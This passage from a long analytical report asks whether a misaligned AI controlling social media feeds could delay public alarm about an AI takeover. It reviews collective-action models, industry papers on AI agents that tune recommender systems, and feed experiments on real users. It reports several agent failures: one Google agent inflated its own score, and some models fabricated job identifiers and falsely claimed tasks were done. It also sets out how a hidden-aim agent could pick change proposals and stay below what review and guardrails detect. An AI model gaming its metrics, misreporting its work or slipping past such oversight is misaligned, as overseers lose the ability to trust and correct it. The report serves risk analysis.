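In this crowd, everyone eventually speaks as long as the feed hides no more than 19% of speakers, but at 19% it takes 16 rounds instead of four. If people have to act by a deadline, such as Kokotajlo's last day on which they could still prevent a takeover, that delay may be enough for an AI to succeed.

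Outside channels make suppression much less effective. When they supply half of what people see, hiding 50% of speakers on the firm's own feed hides only 25% overall. The final number of people who speak doesn't fall until the firm hides more than about 38% of speakers on its own feed. Even if it hid all of them, 39 people would still speak.

These figures show that hiding a modest share of speakers can have a large effect, and where the tipping point lies once the thresholds are known. They cannot be used to find the thresholds of a real public, and the results depend heavily on those thresholds. If only five people spoke unprompted and the other 95 had thresholds of 1 to 95, hiding 10% of speakers would leave 41 people speaking instead of 100. The example also assumes that speakers are hidden evenly. An operator who could identify the few people whom others were waiting for might need to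 hide far fewer, and in Granovetter's first crowd hiding one person would be enough.

### When people know that someone is shaping their information

The crowd of 100 takes its feed at face value. Edmond (2011), in *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change*, models citizens who know better. A regime has a certain strength, and it falls if the share of citizens who act against it is greater than that strength. The regime knows how strong it is. Each citizen gets only a noisy signal:

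signal = true strength + hidden push + noise

The regime spends resources to skew what citizens see, making itself look harder to overthrow. Citizens know it has a reason to do this, so they discount what they see. But regimes of different strength skew it by different amounts, so citizens can't tell exactly how much to discount.

Without the push, the outcome depends on how confident citizens must be before they act. If each one acts on at least a 25% chance of success, every regime with strength below 0.75 falls. With the push and very precise signals, even regimes with strength barely above zero survive. Precise signals cluster tightly around one value, so a small push can stop almost everybody from acting. If citizens could pool what they know and act as one, they would see through the push, and every regime with strength below 1 would fall.

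More information can therefore help the manipulator, while more reliable information hurts it. In the version of the model that Edmond solves exactly, a given percentage rise in reliability has twice the effect of the same percentage rise in quantity, in the opposite direction. The ability to manipulate makes a regime more likely to fall when signals are very noisy and each increase in manipulation takes more resources than the last. In Edmond's numerical examples, adding sources the regime could not control did not remove its advantage, a less hopeful result than the one for outside channels in the crowd of 100.

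Edmond counted social media among the technologies that regimes find hard to manipulate, because so many people supply the information. An AI that controlled a large feed would make it more like radio in Nazi Germany, Edmond's example of a medium that brought people more information and was easy to control. But citizens in Edmond's model know who is manipulating them and why. People who had no idea that an AI controlled their feed would not discount what they read there at all, so manipulation might work better than in the model until somebody discovered it.

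None of these models can predict what people would do when they first suspected that a feed was hiding things. If everyone in the crowd of 100 guessed that half the speakers were missing and doubled the number they saw, hiding 50% would have no effect and all 100 would speak. If they took the hiding as a sign that speaking was dangerous, their thresholds might rise instead.

*Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that creators who suspect TikTok of burying their posts change what they post to test and evade the penalty. The Nextdoor paper describes a study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues of Facebook comments that scored as likely rule violations. Commenters became less likely to post similar comments when Facebook removed one and notified them, but the researchers found no significant effect when Facebook filtered the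 comment from view without removing it. People who raise an alarm may react differently. But if they react in the same way, quietly hiding their posts would leave them posting as before, unaware that people who might have joined them could not see enough others speaking up to act.

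## Company reports on AI agents that already tune live feeds

The studies with the crowd of 100 and the simulated feeds assume that the AI already controls the feed. Engineering papers from Google, Meta and the Chinese video company Kuaishou show how much control AI agents had by late 2026. Agents at these companies write ranking changes, test them and discard most of them. At Google's YouTube, they also choose which changes to try on live users, and at Meta, one agent resets part of a live video service every three days. People still decide what the agents should improve and, in most cases, what to launch.

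The papers cover particular models and services, so they aren't enough to estimate what share of all ranking work AI agents do. The teams that built the systems also wrote the papers, so they probably reported successes more readily than failures.

### Ranking posts and changing the ranking system

X's Grok-based model has ranked posts since at least January 2026. X removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", so the model determines which posts are relevant. But the model only predicts how users will respond and cannot change the weights applied to its predictions. It also scores each post independently of the other candidates, so it cannot plan a sequence of posts as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated system did.

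An AI agent that changes the ranking system reads the code, writes a new version, trains a model and studies the results. A ranking model can be biased, but unlike an agent, it has no tools for extending its own influence. The premise that a misaligned AI gains control of a feed is therefore mostly about agents.

X changes its system often. In May it added AI classifiers that sort posts by category and flag spam and rule violations. In July, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026), the company fixed a fault that may have filled more of the main feed with posts from accounts users did not follow. In October its owner, Elon Musk, announced two changes. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. X was developing models to predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it, though IBTimes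 UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) called the effect on feeds uncertain.

Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, also reported a change in the ranking weights: the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose by 29% between August and early December. Mick is a user who reads each release of X's public code with help from an AI model, so this is weaker evidence than a company paper. Mick also found that an AI spam check labels posts that fish for replies, and that the ranking is then supposed to ignore the replies it predicts for them. One switch is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be live. If it is, X already uses one model to label posts and changes their score based on the label, and an operator could do the same to posts on a political topic. Nothing in these accounts suggests that an AI agent decided on any of the changes.

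### How YouTube's agents change what a feed rewards

Agents at YouTube make such changes. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents, both running on Google's Gemini models, that share a record called the experiment journal. The journal lists the configurations the agents have tried, with results on past data and, for those that reached that stage, on live users.

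The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training runs and score the results against logged data. The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates in the journal, trains the best ones, tests each on a share of live traffic and records the results. It also ends the experiments of candidates that have fallen in the ranking. Because the live results go back into the journal, the offline agent can avoid changes that look good on past data but don't improve results with real users.

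The agents work on the reward formula, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the ranking model's internal numbers during training) and the architecture (the model's structure). YouTube's model estimates the long-term value of each ranking, so it is closer to the long-horizon systems in the simulations than to a system that considers only immediate results.

To rewrite the reward, the agent first runs queries over YouTube's user logs. It might find that videos people share also get longer watch times. It then writes a new formula, trains a model on it and checks how well the model's scores match behaviour such as long watches. In one launch, the agent replaced a formula of the form (A + B) × C with D × (A + B) × C, where D reflects whether the user is actively engaging with the site. If D were 0.5 for someone who had left a video running, the new formula would give half the reward the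 old one did.

Wang and colleagues write that the agent can "redefine the business logic of success", but people chose the metrics for the live experiments and ranked them by importance in the agents' instructions, which also set limits such as not letting a certain metric rise by more than 1%. Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the final results. In between, the agents run about 100 experiments a week without using any engineers' time, while people run roughly one to ten.

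On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the human launches from the previous six months on the site-wide metric, and 73% on the metric for the part of YouTube the agents worked on. The comparison includes only launches, so it leaves out failed experiments by both agents and people. The agents also tuned four settings in the reward in two weeks, after people had spent months failing to find values that improved both metrics.

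Another Google agent improved its score without improving its recommendations. *RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent redesigned a model that finds candidate items. During training, the model has to pick the right item out of a batch. The agent cut the batch from about 8,000 items to 1,000, which raised the score only because there were fewer wrong answers to choose from. People noticed and reversed the change. The agent was trying to raise the score its developers had given it and had no hidden aim, but this is still the clearest case in these papers of an agent doing something its developers did not intend.

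### Meta's agents for ads, search and video

Meta announced its Ranking Engineer Agent, or REA, in March 2026. REA works only on the models that rank ads. It proposes a plan with an estimate of the computing it will need. Once an engineer approves the plan, the agent starts training jobs, shuts down while they run and restarts to read the results, sometimes over several weeks. Engineers go through a checklist to grant it access, and it pauses or stops when it reaches its computing budget.

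Three engineers using REA delivered proposals for eight models, which would have taken 16 engineers at the old rate of two per model. Meta also credits REA with doubling "average model accuracy over baseline" across six models but does not define the measure. A literal doubling seems unlikely, because a follow-up paper by many of the same people reports that prediction error fell by only 0.44% to 2.56% on its main test model.

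That follow-up, *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026), describes a system in which a person frequently checks the agent's work. The reviewer approves the agent's hypothesis or substitutes another, confirms the planned experiments and computing, checks the results, then revises the proposal and sends it through the company's standard review. The agent edits a separate copy of the code. Its recurring mistakes included calling functions that do not exist and promoting a change after a single lucky run. Weaker language models also made up job identifiers and falsely reported finishing tasks.

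*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes a longer run on a Meta search service, in which an agent improved the model that ranks the suggestions users see when they tap the search bar, before they type anything. In 31 days the agent tested 1,097 changes and kept 325. The final model raised the number of searches by 0.23% in a live test but also made the suggestions slower to appear. An agent told only to improve quality does not point out this trade-off on its own. The agent never ran a live experiment. Engineers chose the objective after dropping an earlier one that rewarded the model for predicting the obvious. They also steered the agent away from dead ends and reviewed the final model.

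Several of the agent's changes were designs that Meta's team had never tried, though they came from published research and industry practice. This fits with *AutoRSE* (2026), a benchmark that gave agents 12 hours to improve leading recommendation algorithms. The agents succeeded, but ideas from human experts and recent research led to much larger improvements than the agents' own.

CORAL, the Meta agent with the most direct control over a live service, was tested on two social platforms (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *CORAL*). On a video service, it decides how many candidate videos each source may supply, within a fixed total, but it does not rewrite code. Every three days it reads summary statistics for each source and the results of its last three cycles, then proposes new shares. Ordinary software scales back any proposal that would exceed the total, and CORAL then applies the result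 to the live service.

CORAL's first attempt raised watch time slightly, and its second had no clear effect. After several more cycles, it reached a configuration that raised viewing sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15%. When it set different shares for different groups, sessions rose by 0.23% among new users with little history. On the other platform, it cut computing costs by millions of dollars a year without a measurable loss of engagement.

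A human supervisor monitors CORAL's decisions and their effects but does not have to approve each configuration before it goes live. Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to replace this supervision "progressively" as confidence in the agent grows. The guardrails check that a configuration is feasible, limit the size of each change and apply safety constraints. The researchers suggest that the agent could next work on the ranking logic itself, among other things.

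### How many ideas get through review

Kuaishou has published the most complete figures on what happens to agents' ideas. *AgentX* (2026) reports that the company's agents produced 374 ideas in three weeks, of which 106 passed checks that included human review. The agents coded and launched 100 of those as live tests, and ten did well enough for full release.

In 65% of rejections, another experiment already held the setting that the agent tried to change. Only 7.5% were for breaking a hard limit, such as the list of settings that agents may touch. If a live test severely damages an important metric, the system blocks the change. It refers moderate cases to a person, who can let the change proceed if the gain is large enough.

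AgentX also rewrites its own instructions. One agent diagnoses failures in past sessions, another edits a single agent's instructions, and the system runs the same tasks with the old and new versions. It adopts the new version only if that version scores better and preserves the rules on human review. This process has been used in production once, on the agent that generates ideas, and that agent's score rose from 75% to 98% over five rounds. In Kastner's story, each model passes a secret loyalty to its successor. An agent that edits later agents' instructions has a much weaker form of that power because people can read the edits.

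### From better engagement to political influence

The live tests mostly found small gains.

| System | What the agents changed | Result in live tests | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube, watch page | Optimiser, architecture, reward | −0.02% to +0.06% site-wide; +0.06% to +0.21% on the page | Wang and colleagues |
| YouTube, second surface | Optimiser, architecture | +0.03% and +0.08% site-wide; +0.16% and +1.10% on the surface | Wang and colleagues |
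| Google, RecEvolve | Model that finds candidates | +3.77% user satisfaction | Pan and colleagues |
| Meta, search suggestions | Ranking model | +0.23% searches | Li and colleagues |
| Meta, CORAL | Shares of candidate sources | +0.16% sessions, +0.15% watch time | Azhar and colleagues |
| Kuaishou, main feed | Eight changes together | +0.561% time in the app | *AgentX* |

For someone who opens an app ten times a day, 0.16% more sessions means one extra visit about every two months. RecEvolve's result is a clear exception, and *NOVA* (2026), which describes another agent that redesigns commercial recommenders, reports an increase in sales value.

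Small engagement gains are weak evidence that an agent could do little harm. Engineers have tuned these systems for years, so there is probably not much easy engagement left to find. An agent could also play down a subject without raising engagement, as long as it avoided a drop that people noticed.

In the same results, YouTube's live tests could distinguish a site-wide gain of 0.06% from zero, which gives an idea of how large a loss would be noticed. If a subject accounts for 1% of viewing and a tilt cuts viewing of it by 5%, total viewing would fall by 0.05%, near the limit of what such a test can detect. The loss would be smaller if people watched something else instead. Even a detectable loss would not reveal its cause, because these results measure engagement, satisfaction, speed, cost and accuracy, not which political views people saw.

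None of the papers describes an agent pursuing a political aim, and in all of them operators set the goals. But an agent with a hidden aim might not have to disobey its operators. If several changes would pass the tests, it could propose the one that also suited its aim. Meta's search agent got 325 changes past its offline test, so there may be many to choose from. The agent would need information on how each change affected the subject of its aim, though, and CORAL's summary statistics would not provide that.

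To carry out the scenario, an agent would need a combination of access that none of these agents has.

| What it would need | Nearest existing access | What now stands in between |
|---|---|---|
| Data on which posts and users matter to its aim | YouTube's agent can query user logs | Engineers grant REA's access through checklists |
| Freedom to rank posts differently by subject | YouTube's agent can rewrite the reward | Kuaishou limits the settings agents may change; reviewers approve each A-MLE hypothesis |
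| Power to launch to all users | CORAL applies its configurations directly | Engineers review final results at YouTube and control the live test for Meta's search model |
| Influence over the tests that judge it | RecEvolve's agent inflated an offline score | Companies run live tests on metrics that people chose |
| A way to keep its aim between sessions | Journals and shared notes carry lessons forward | People can read these records and reverse changes |

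No single agent faces all of these barriers. CORAL needs the least approval before a change goes live, but it also controls the least, since it only moves shares between sources. YouTube's agents can change much more, but engineers review their results at the end. The risk would grow if a company let an agent change as much as YouTube's can with as little approval as CORAL needs. CORAL would be roughly in that position if it took on ranking logic and lost its supervisor.

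Human review may be weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who sees that a change raised watch time has little reason to ask what else it did. Automated guardrails also have gaps. A limit on each change does not by itself limit the total. CORAL's three-day cycle allows about 120 changes a year, and a source whose share grew by 1% each time would more than triple its share in that year. CORAL must also keep its adjustments within a fixed range, which prevents unlimited drift, but neither limit applies to the subject matter of the videos.

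The AI doing this work can come from outside the platform company. Meta's search agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Gao and colleagues also tried A-MLE with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the more capable models from each company could operate its workflow. Rival platforms might therefore use copies of the same model. If that model had a hidden aim, their feeds would be a less reliable check on each other, although each copy would still have to get past its own platform's approvals.

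## Experiments run by Meta, or with its help, on its own users

Meta has also run experiments, several of them with university researchers, that measured users' votes, moods and political attitudes. Watch time and sessions are weak evidence of what users believe. The experiments are the largest published tests of what the owner of a feed can do to its users. All took place between 2010 and 2020, years before agents such as CORAL, though the newest results came out in March 2026.

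### A voting message to 61 million people

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, Facebook placed a message at the top of the feed for almost every adult in the country who opened the site. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012) compared three randomly assigned groups. About 60 million people saw a message that urged them to vote, linked to a polling-place finder, offered an "I Voted" button and showed the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked it. Another 611,000 saw the same message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message.

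The researchers matched 6.3 million users to public voting records. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw the version with faces than among those who saw nothing. The version without faces made no measurable difference. Both estimates are imprecise despite the large samples. The true effect of the version with faces could be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points, and the version without faces could have raised turnout by half a point.

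The faces raised the share of people who clicked "I Voted" by 2.1 percentage points, about five times their effect on actual voting. An operator who judged a campaign by clicks would have greatly overestimated its effect on turnout.

Most of the estimated effect came through close friends. Bond and colleagues counted two users as close friends if they interacted on Facebook much more often than most pairs of friends in the sample. The average user had about ten close friends and 139 other friends. For each close friend who received the message with faces, a person's own chance of voting rose by 0.22 percentage points. Other friends had no detectable influence on voting. The researchers credited the message with about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through close friends, together 0.14% of the voting-age population. The estimate for close friends is uncertain, because chance alone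 could have produced an effect of up to 0.17 points per friend.

The direct figure is also conservative because it leaves out users the researchers could not match to a voting record. If the message had worked equally well on all 60 million recipients, it would have added about 234,000 votes directly. Bond and colleagues did not assume this, because unmatched users might respond differently.

Facebook repeated the test in the 2012 presidential election. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) matched 15 million users to voting records in 13 states. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to both a banner and feed stories about friends who had voted, and 73.91% among people assigned to neither, a gap that could be due to chance. After the researchers adjusted for whether people had voted in 2010, the estimated increase was 0.24 percentage points,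 with a range of 0.03 to 0.44. They estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes, 180,000 of them through close friends.

The 2012 experiment also tested the banner and the feed stories separately. Each close friend assigned to the banner raised a person's chance of voting by about 0.10 percentage points, while the feed stories had almost no effect on friends' voting. The operator's own message may therefore influence users' friends more than a post slipped into the feed. But the stories also lacked the button and the polling-place link, so placement may not explain the difference.

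Neither message favoured a candidate. An operator who reminded only one candidate's supporters would add to that candidate's margin. In a state with 10 million adults, extra turnout of 0.14% is 14,000 voters, so reminding only half of the adults might be worth about 7,000 votes. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Some of the gain would be lost because the reminder would also bring out friends who support the other candidate, and people could easily expose a banner shown only to one party's supporters by comparing screens.

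These results are still the strongest evidence in this section that a platform can influence people. But they concern an easy act that most recipients already approved of, so they provide little evidence about whether a message could change someone's mind or persuade them to take a risk.

### Hiding friends' emotional posts

In January 2012, Facebook tested whether the emotions expressed in a feed affect its readers' own emotions. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes the one-week experiment on 689,003 users. For some users, the feed omitted a portion of friends' posts containing positive words, and for others, a portion of those containing negative words. Each such post had between a 10% and a 90% chance of being omitted whenever the user loaded the feed, but it stayed on the friend's own page.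 Comparison groups had a similar number of posts omitted at random, so any difference between the groups should come from the posts' emotional content rather than from seeing fewer posts.

When the feed hid positive posts, the share of positive words in users' own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When it hid negative posts, negative words fell by 0.07 points and positive words rose by 0.06. The largest of these effects was 0.02 standard deviations, which would move someone in the middle of a ranking of 100 people by less than one place.

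The study also measured mood only indirectly, through the words people wrote. People who read fewer cheerful posts might write fewer cheerful words just by imitating the tone around them. Kramer and colleagues argued that imitation could not explain why people who saw fewer posts expressing one emotion also wrote more words expressing the opposite one, but these were the smallest effects they found. They also argued that tiny effects matter at Facebook's scale, where theirs would have altered hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day.

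Hiding positive posts had a more visible side effect, reducing the number of words users wrote by about 3%. YouTube's live tests can now detect a change of 0.06% in a site-wide metric. If an AI made a feed gloomier, the effect might therefore show up in the company's engagement figures well before anyone's mood changed much.

Nobody asked the users whether they wanted to take part, and the paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its rules on human research did not apply because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. In July 2014 the journal that published the paper added a notice by its editor-in-chief, Verma, titled *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma accepted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the federal rules on consent,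 but called it "a matter of concern" that the company may not have fully respected the principles behind those rules.

*The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)*, a later paper on voting reminders, reports that no major platform is known to have admitted to a similar manipulation since, and suggests that the criticism is the reason. If so, the dispute may have discouraged companies from publishing such tests more than from running them.

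### Five changes to Facebook and Instagram in 2020

For the 2020 US presidential election, Meta agreed to a more careful arrangement, in which academics worked with its researchers on experiments with consenting users. The academics took no money from Meta and filed their analysis plans before they had data. They kept the final say over the papers, which Meta had no right to block, but Meta still ran the systems and supplied the data.

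Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched users from the ranked feed to a chronological one (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). In a companion experiment, Facebook removed every reshared post from participants' feeds (*Reshares on social media amplify political news*, 2023). Nyhan, Settle and colleagues lowered the ranking of everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023).

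One of the other two treatments removed political ads, and the other removed access to Facebook or Instagram. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid people $150 to stay off one of the two services for six weeks and paid a comparison group $25 to stay off for one week. The most recent paper, *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026), covers the removal of political ads.

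In the table, affective polarisation means dislike of the other party's supporters and politicians compared with one's own.

| Treatment | Change in what people saw or did | Change in attitudes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed, 3 months | More political and untrustworthy content, less uncivil content | No significant change | Guess and colleagues |
| No reshares, 3 months | Less political news, fewer clicks and reactions | No detectable change in opinions | *Reshares on social media amplify political news* |
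| Fewer posts from like-minded sources, 3 months | Like-minded share down from 53.7% to 36.2% | Within 0.03 s.d. on seven of eight measures | Nyhan and colleagues |
| No political ads, 6 weeks | From 23 ads a week to none on Facebook, from 6 to none on Instagram | Polarisation changed by less than 0.043 s.d., if at all | Allcott and colleagues, 2026 |
| Leaving Facebook or Instagram, 6 weeks | Days of use down by about 83% | Affective polarisation down 0.03 s.d., not significant | Allcott and colleagues, 2024 |

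The like-minded experiment, which had 23,377 participants, gives the best sense of scale. In a day, a typical participant saw 143 like-minded posts out of 267 with an ordinary feed and 92 out of 255 with the altered feed. Some of the replacements came from the other side, whose share rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and the rest came from politically mixed sources.

Seven of the eight main attitude measures barely changed. The eighth, which tracked how closely people's votes and candidate ratings matched their ideology, changed by 0.056 standard deviations, but this estimate was less precise. The researchers also made 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with strong views or little political knowledge, and found no significant effect in any.

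One reason may be that politics is a small part of Facebook. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw, which would be roughly 18 of those 267 daily views. Participants also undid some of the change, because they were more likely to click on, comment on or share the like-minded posts they still saw.

The same experiment is evidence against one obstacle to a quiet tilt, the risk that a drop in engagement would reveal it. Facebook changed the political leaning of the source for about one post in six, and the time people spent on Facebook did not measurably fall. A company-wide test with millions of users might have detected a drop too small to measure in this sample.

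### What people knew, and how they voted

The experiments changed participants' knowledge of the news more than their opinions. Without reshares, participants knew less about current events. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on a test that mixed real news events with invented ones, a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everyone else. They were less likely to know, for example, that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor. They may also have become slightly better at rejecting false stories, but that result was not significant after correction for testing many outcomes.

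This is relevant to delaying alarm, because a feed evidently affects which events people know about, even when it does not change their politics. But the effect was modest even though the treatment removed almost all of the service, and people still got most of their news in other ways.

Political participation also fell, by 0.167 standard deviations among people who left Facebook and 0.090 among people who left Instagram. This was mainly because they posted about politics and signed petitions online less often. Some of the drop is close to automatic, since people who have left Facebook have one fewer place to post. Voter turnout did not change significantly.

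The most disputable estimate is that leaving Facebook lowered net votes for Donald Trump by 0.026 per person, on a scale that counts a Trump vote as 1, a Biden vote as −1 and anything else as 0. That is equivalent to 1.3% of Trump voters switching to Biden. The estimate just missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Opinions of Trump did not change significantly, which is a reason to doubt that votes did. But an effect of that size could decide a close election, and the experiment does not rule it out.

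Allcott and colleagues invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and the final sample was 19,857, fewer than one in 500. Weighting corrected for differences in party, race, education and activity, but it could not correct for any other traits that make a person willing to give up Facebook for $150.

Allcott and colleagues (2025) report another result from the same project in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for one week. For Instagram, the gain was 0.041 standard deviations. Both effects are larger than any Facebook produced by hiding emotional posts for a week, but quitting a service is a far bigger change than filtering it.

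### Why a null result on ads can hide an effect

The advertising experiment covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. On average, removing political ads had no detectable effect on their knowledge, polarisation, turnout, donations or opinions of Trump. Two features of the ads help to explain this. Campaigns showed them mostly to their own supporters, and 46% of presidential ads on Facebook were meant to raise money, while only 26% were meant to persuade.

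The treatment also removed both parties' ads. If each side's ads work a little on its own supporters, the two effects partly cancel in the average, so Allcott and colleagues estimated them separately. Seeing the ads added an estimated 0.023 net votes for Biden per Democrat (range −0.004 to 0.049) and 0.013 net votes for Trump per Republican (range −0.021 to 0.046). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero.

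An operator could remove only one side's ads. Democrats were 60% of the partisan users in the sample, so hiding Democratic ads from them would have reduced Biden's margin among those users by about 1.4 points if the point estimate is right. The plausible range runs from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 2.9. These data don't establish that such a move would work or that it would be harmless.

The experiment rules out more than 30 net votes for every $1,000 of advertising. The paper cites an earlier estimate of about six for television ads, so Facebook ads could be as effective as television ads and still produce this null result.

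### The dispute over Facebook's emergency measures

Facebook changed the comparison feed while the 2020 experiments were running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, drew attention to 63 temporary "break-glass" changes that the company made around the election to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper on chronological feeds had not reported these changes.

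Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Readers could take this to mean that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. Using a separate Facebook dataset on links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment. They concluded that the emergency measures might account for a considerable part of the gap.

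A rough calculation puts the gap without the measures at about 22% instead of 40.9%, assuming they cut untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% throughout the experiment and did not affect the chronological feed. The ranked feed would still have shown less untrustworthy content, but the difference would have been roughly half as large. The true correction could be smaller, because the measures did not cover the whole experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and Bagchi and colleagues acknowledged that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate.

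*Science*, which had published the original paper, ran an editorial on the matter and a letter in reply from Guess and colleagues. They had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have changed the results. According to Courthouse News, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the journal's editor that Facebook had said publicly that it was changing its algorithm, but that the researchers had not discussed the subject much. Meta said it had been open about the measures.

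The criticism weakens the finding about misinformation more than the finding about attitudes. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed unusually clean, the two groups differed more than usual in how much untrustworthy content they saw, yet their attitudes ended up about the same. But the measures could have changed the ranked feed in other ways, and the public does not know exactly when most of them were active or what each one did.

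Bagchi and colleagues warned that a company could change its ranking to look better while researchers were studying it. An AI in control of the ranking system could do the same. The academics who worked on the 2020 experiments controlled the analysis and had access to data that outsiders rarely see, but they did not control the ordinary feed. A test that compares an altered feed with the normal one can miss a bias present in both.

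### What a deliberate campaign would do differently

None of the 2020 treatments tried to persuade people of anything. The like-minded experiment showed liberals less content from liberals and conservatives less from conservatives, so any influence would have pushed the two groups in opposite directions, whereas a campaign for a candidate would push everyone the same way. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they warned that an increase might have a larger effect. They also had a rule for stopping the experiment before the election if it changed participants' welfare much more than expected. A misaligned AI would have no such rule, so it might choose treatments that researchers avoid.

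The experiments were also short. Suppose, for illustration, that a tilt moves opinion by 0.02 s.d. a month, which would be hard to detect in most of these studies. If nothing fades, the total after a year is 0.24 s.d. If half of the accumulated effect fades each month, it never exceeds 0.04 s.d. These cases would be very hard to distinguish in a three-month experiment. In the like-minded experiment, people who had been on Facebook for longer did not respond differently, but this is only indirect evidence about what years of a tilted feed would do. Earlier exposure to ranked feeds may also have already shaped people's views, in which case switching the ranking off might change little.

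Minds are especially hard to change during a presidential campaign. In the 2020 experiment on leaving Facebook and Instagram, the comparison groups reported getting political information 26 times a week from all sources. Leaving either service reduced that by about one. In an earlier experiment with 2,897 people, before the 2018 midterm elections, leaving Facebook reduced polarisation on political issues by 0.10 standard deviations. The much larger 2020 experiment ruled out a change of more than 0.04. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the saturated campaign may explain the difference, though the two studies also asked about different issues. If saturation is the reason, a feed might have more influence over a subject few people have heard about, such as a newly discovered fault in an AI system, but none of these experiments tested such a subject.

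The 2020 experiments also changed only the participants' feeds. Friends, journalists and politicians kept their ordinary feeds, so participants could still hear from them what their own feeds had left out. If an operator altered everybody's feed, people would be less able to learn from others what they had missed, but far more people could notice the change.

More than four-fifths of the votes that the voting message is estimated to have added came through friends, and simply comparing people who saw it with people who did not would have missed nearly all of those votes. Effects on opinion could spread the same way. Meta could test for this by giving whole towns or circles of friends the same altered feed and comparing them with others. The 2020 experiments assigned people individually instead.

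## Experiments by outside researchers on live feeds

Without a platform company's help, outside researchers can change what individual volunteers see, but they can't give a whole town the same altered feed. They can pay volunteers to use a different feed setting or have them install a browser extension that reorders posts before they reach the screen. With both methods, researchers have found shifts in opinion that did not appear in the 2020 experiments at Meta.

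### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed, "For you", and a chronological one, "Following". That summer, Gauthier and colleagues, who worked independently of X, recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed surveys before and after the experiment.

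The researchers knew which feed each person had used before, so they could run two experiments at once. They compared people who switched to the other feed with people who stayed, separately for the 1,206 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the ranked feed.

People who switched to the ranked feed became more conservative on several questions. The last column shows the difference in percentage points and the range that probably contains the true effect.

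| Opinion or behaviour | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of top policy priorities that Republicans favour, such as immigration and crime | 37.8% | 42.5% | +4.7 (0.7 to 8.7) |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | +5.5 (0.8 to 10.2) |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | +7.4 (1.8 to 13.0) |
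| Follows at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | +3.7 (0.5 to 7.0) |

An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, with a range of 0.04 to 0.21. Party allegiance and affective polarisation did not change.

Switching the algorithm off had no measurable effect on any of these opinions. The same index moved by less than 0.02 standard deviations, in a group three times as large. The chronological-feed experiment at Meta in 2020 also found no effect on attitudes, but it too had only switched a ranked feed off, and nobody had tested what happens when people start using one.

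### Why the effect might outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain the result. The ranked feed introduces users to conservative activists, some users follow them, and the activists' posts keep appearing after those users return to a chronological feed.

To see what the algorithm promoted, the researchers had several hundred participants run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one. Liberal posts rose much less, from 32.0% to 33.0%, though they still outnumbered conservative ones. The largest change was in posts from news organisations, which fell from 26.7% of the feed to 11.3%, while political activists and entertainment accounts gained. The ranking system therefore removed more than half of the news, although nobody had designed it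 to do so. This suggests that a platform's ranking might already hide much of the news that an AI trying to delay alarm would want hidden.

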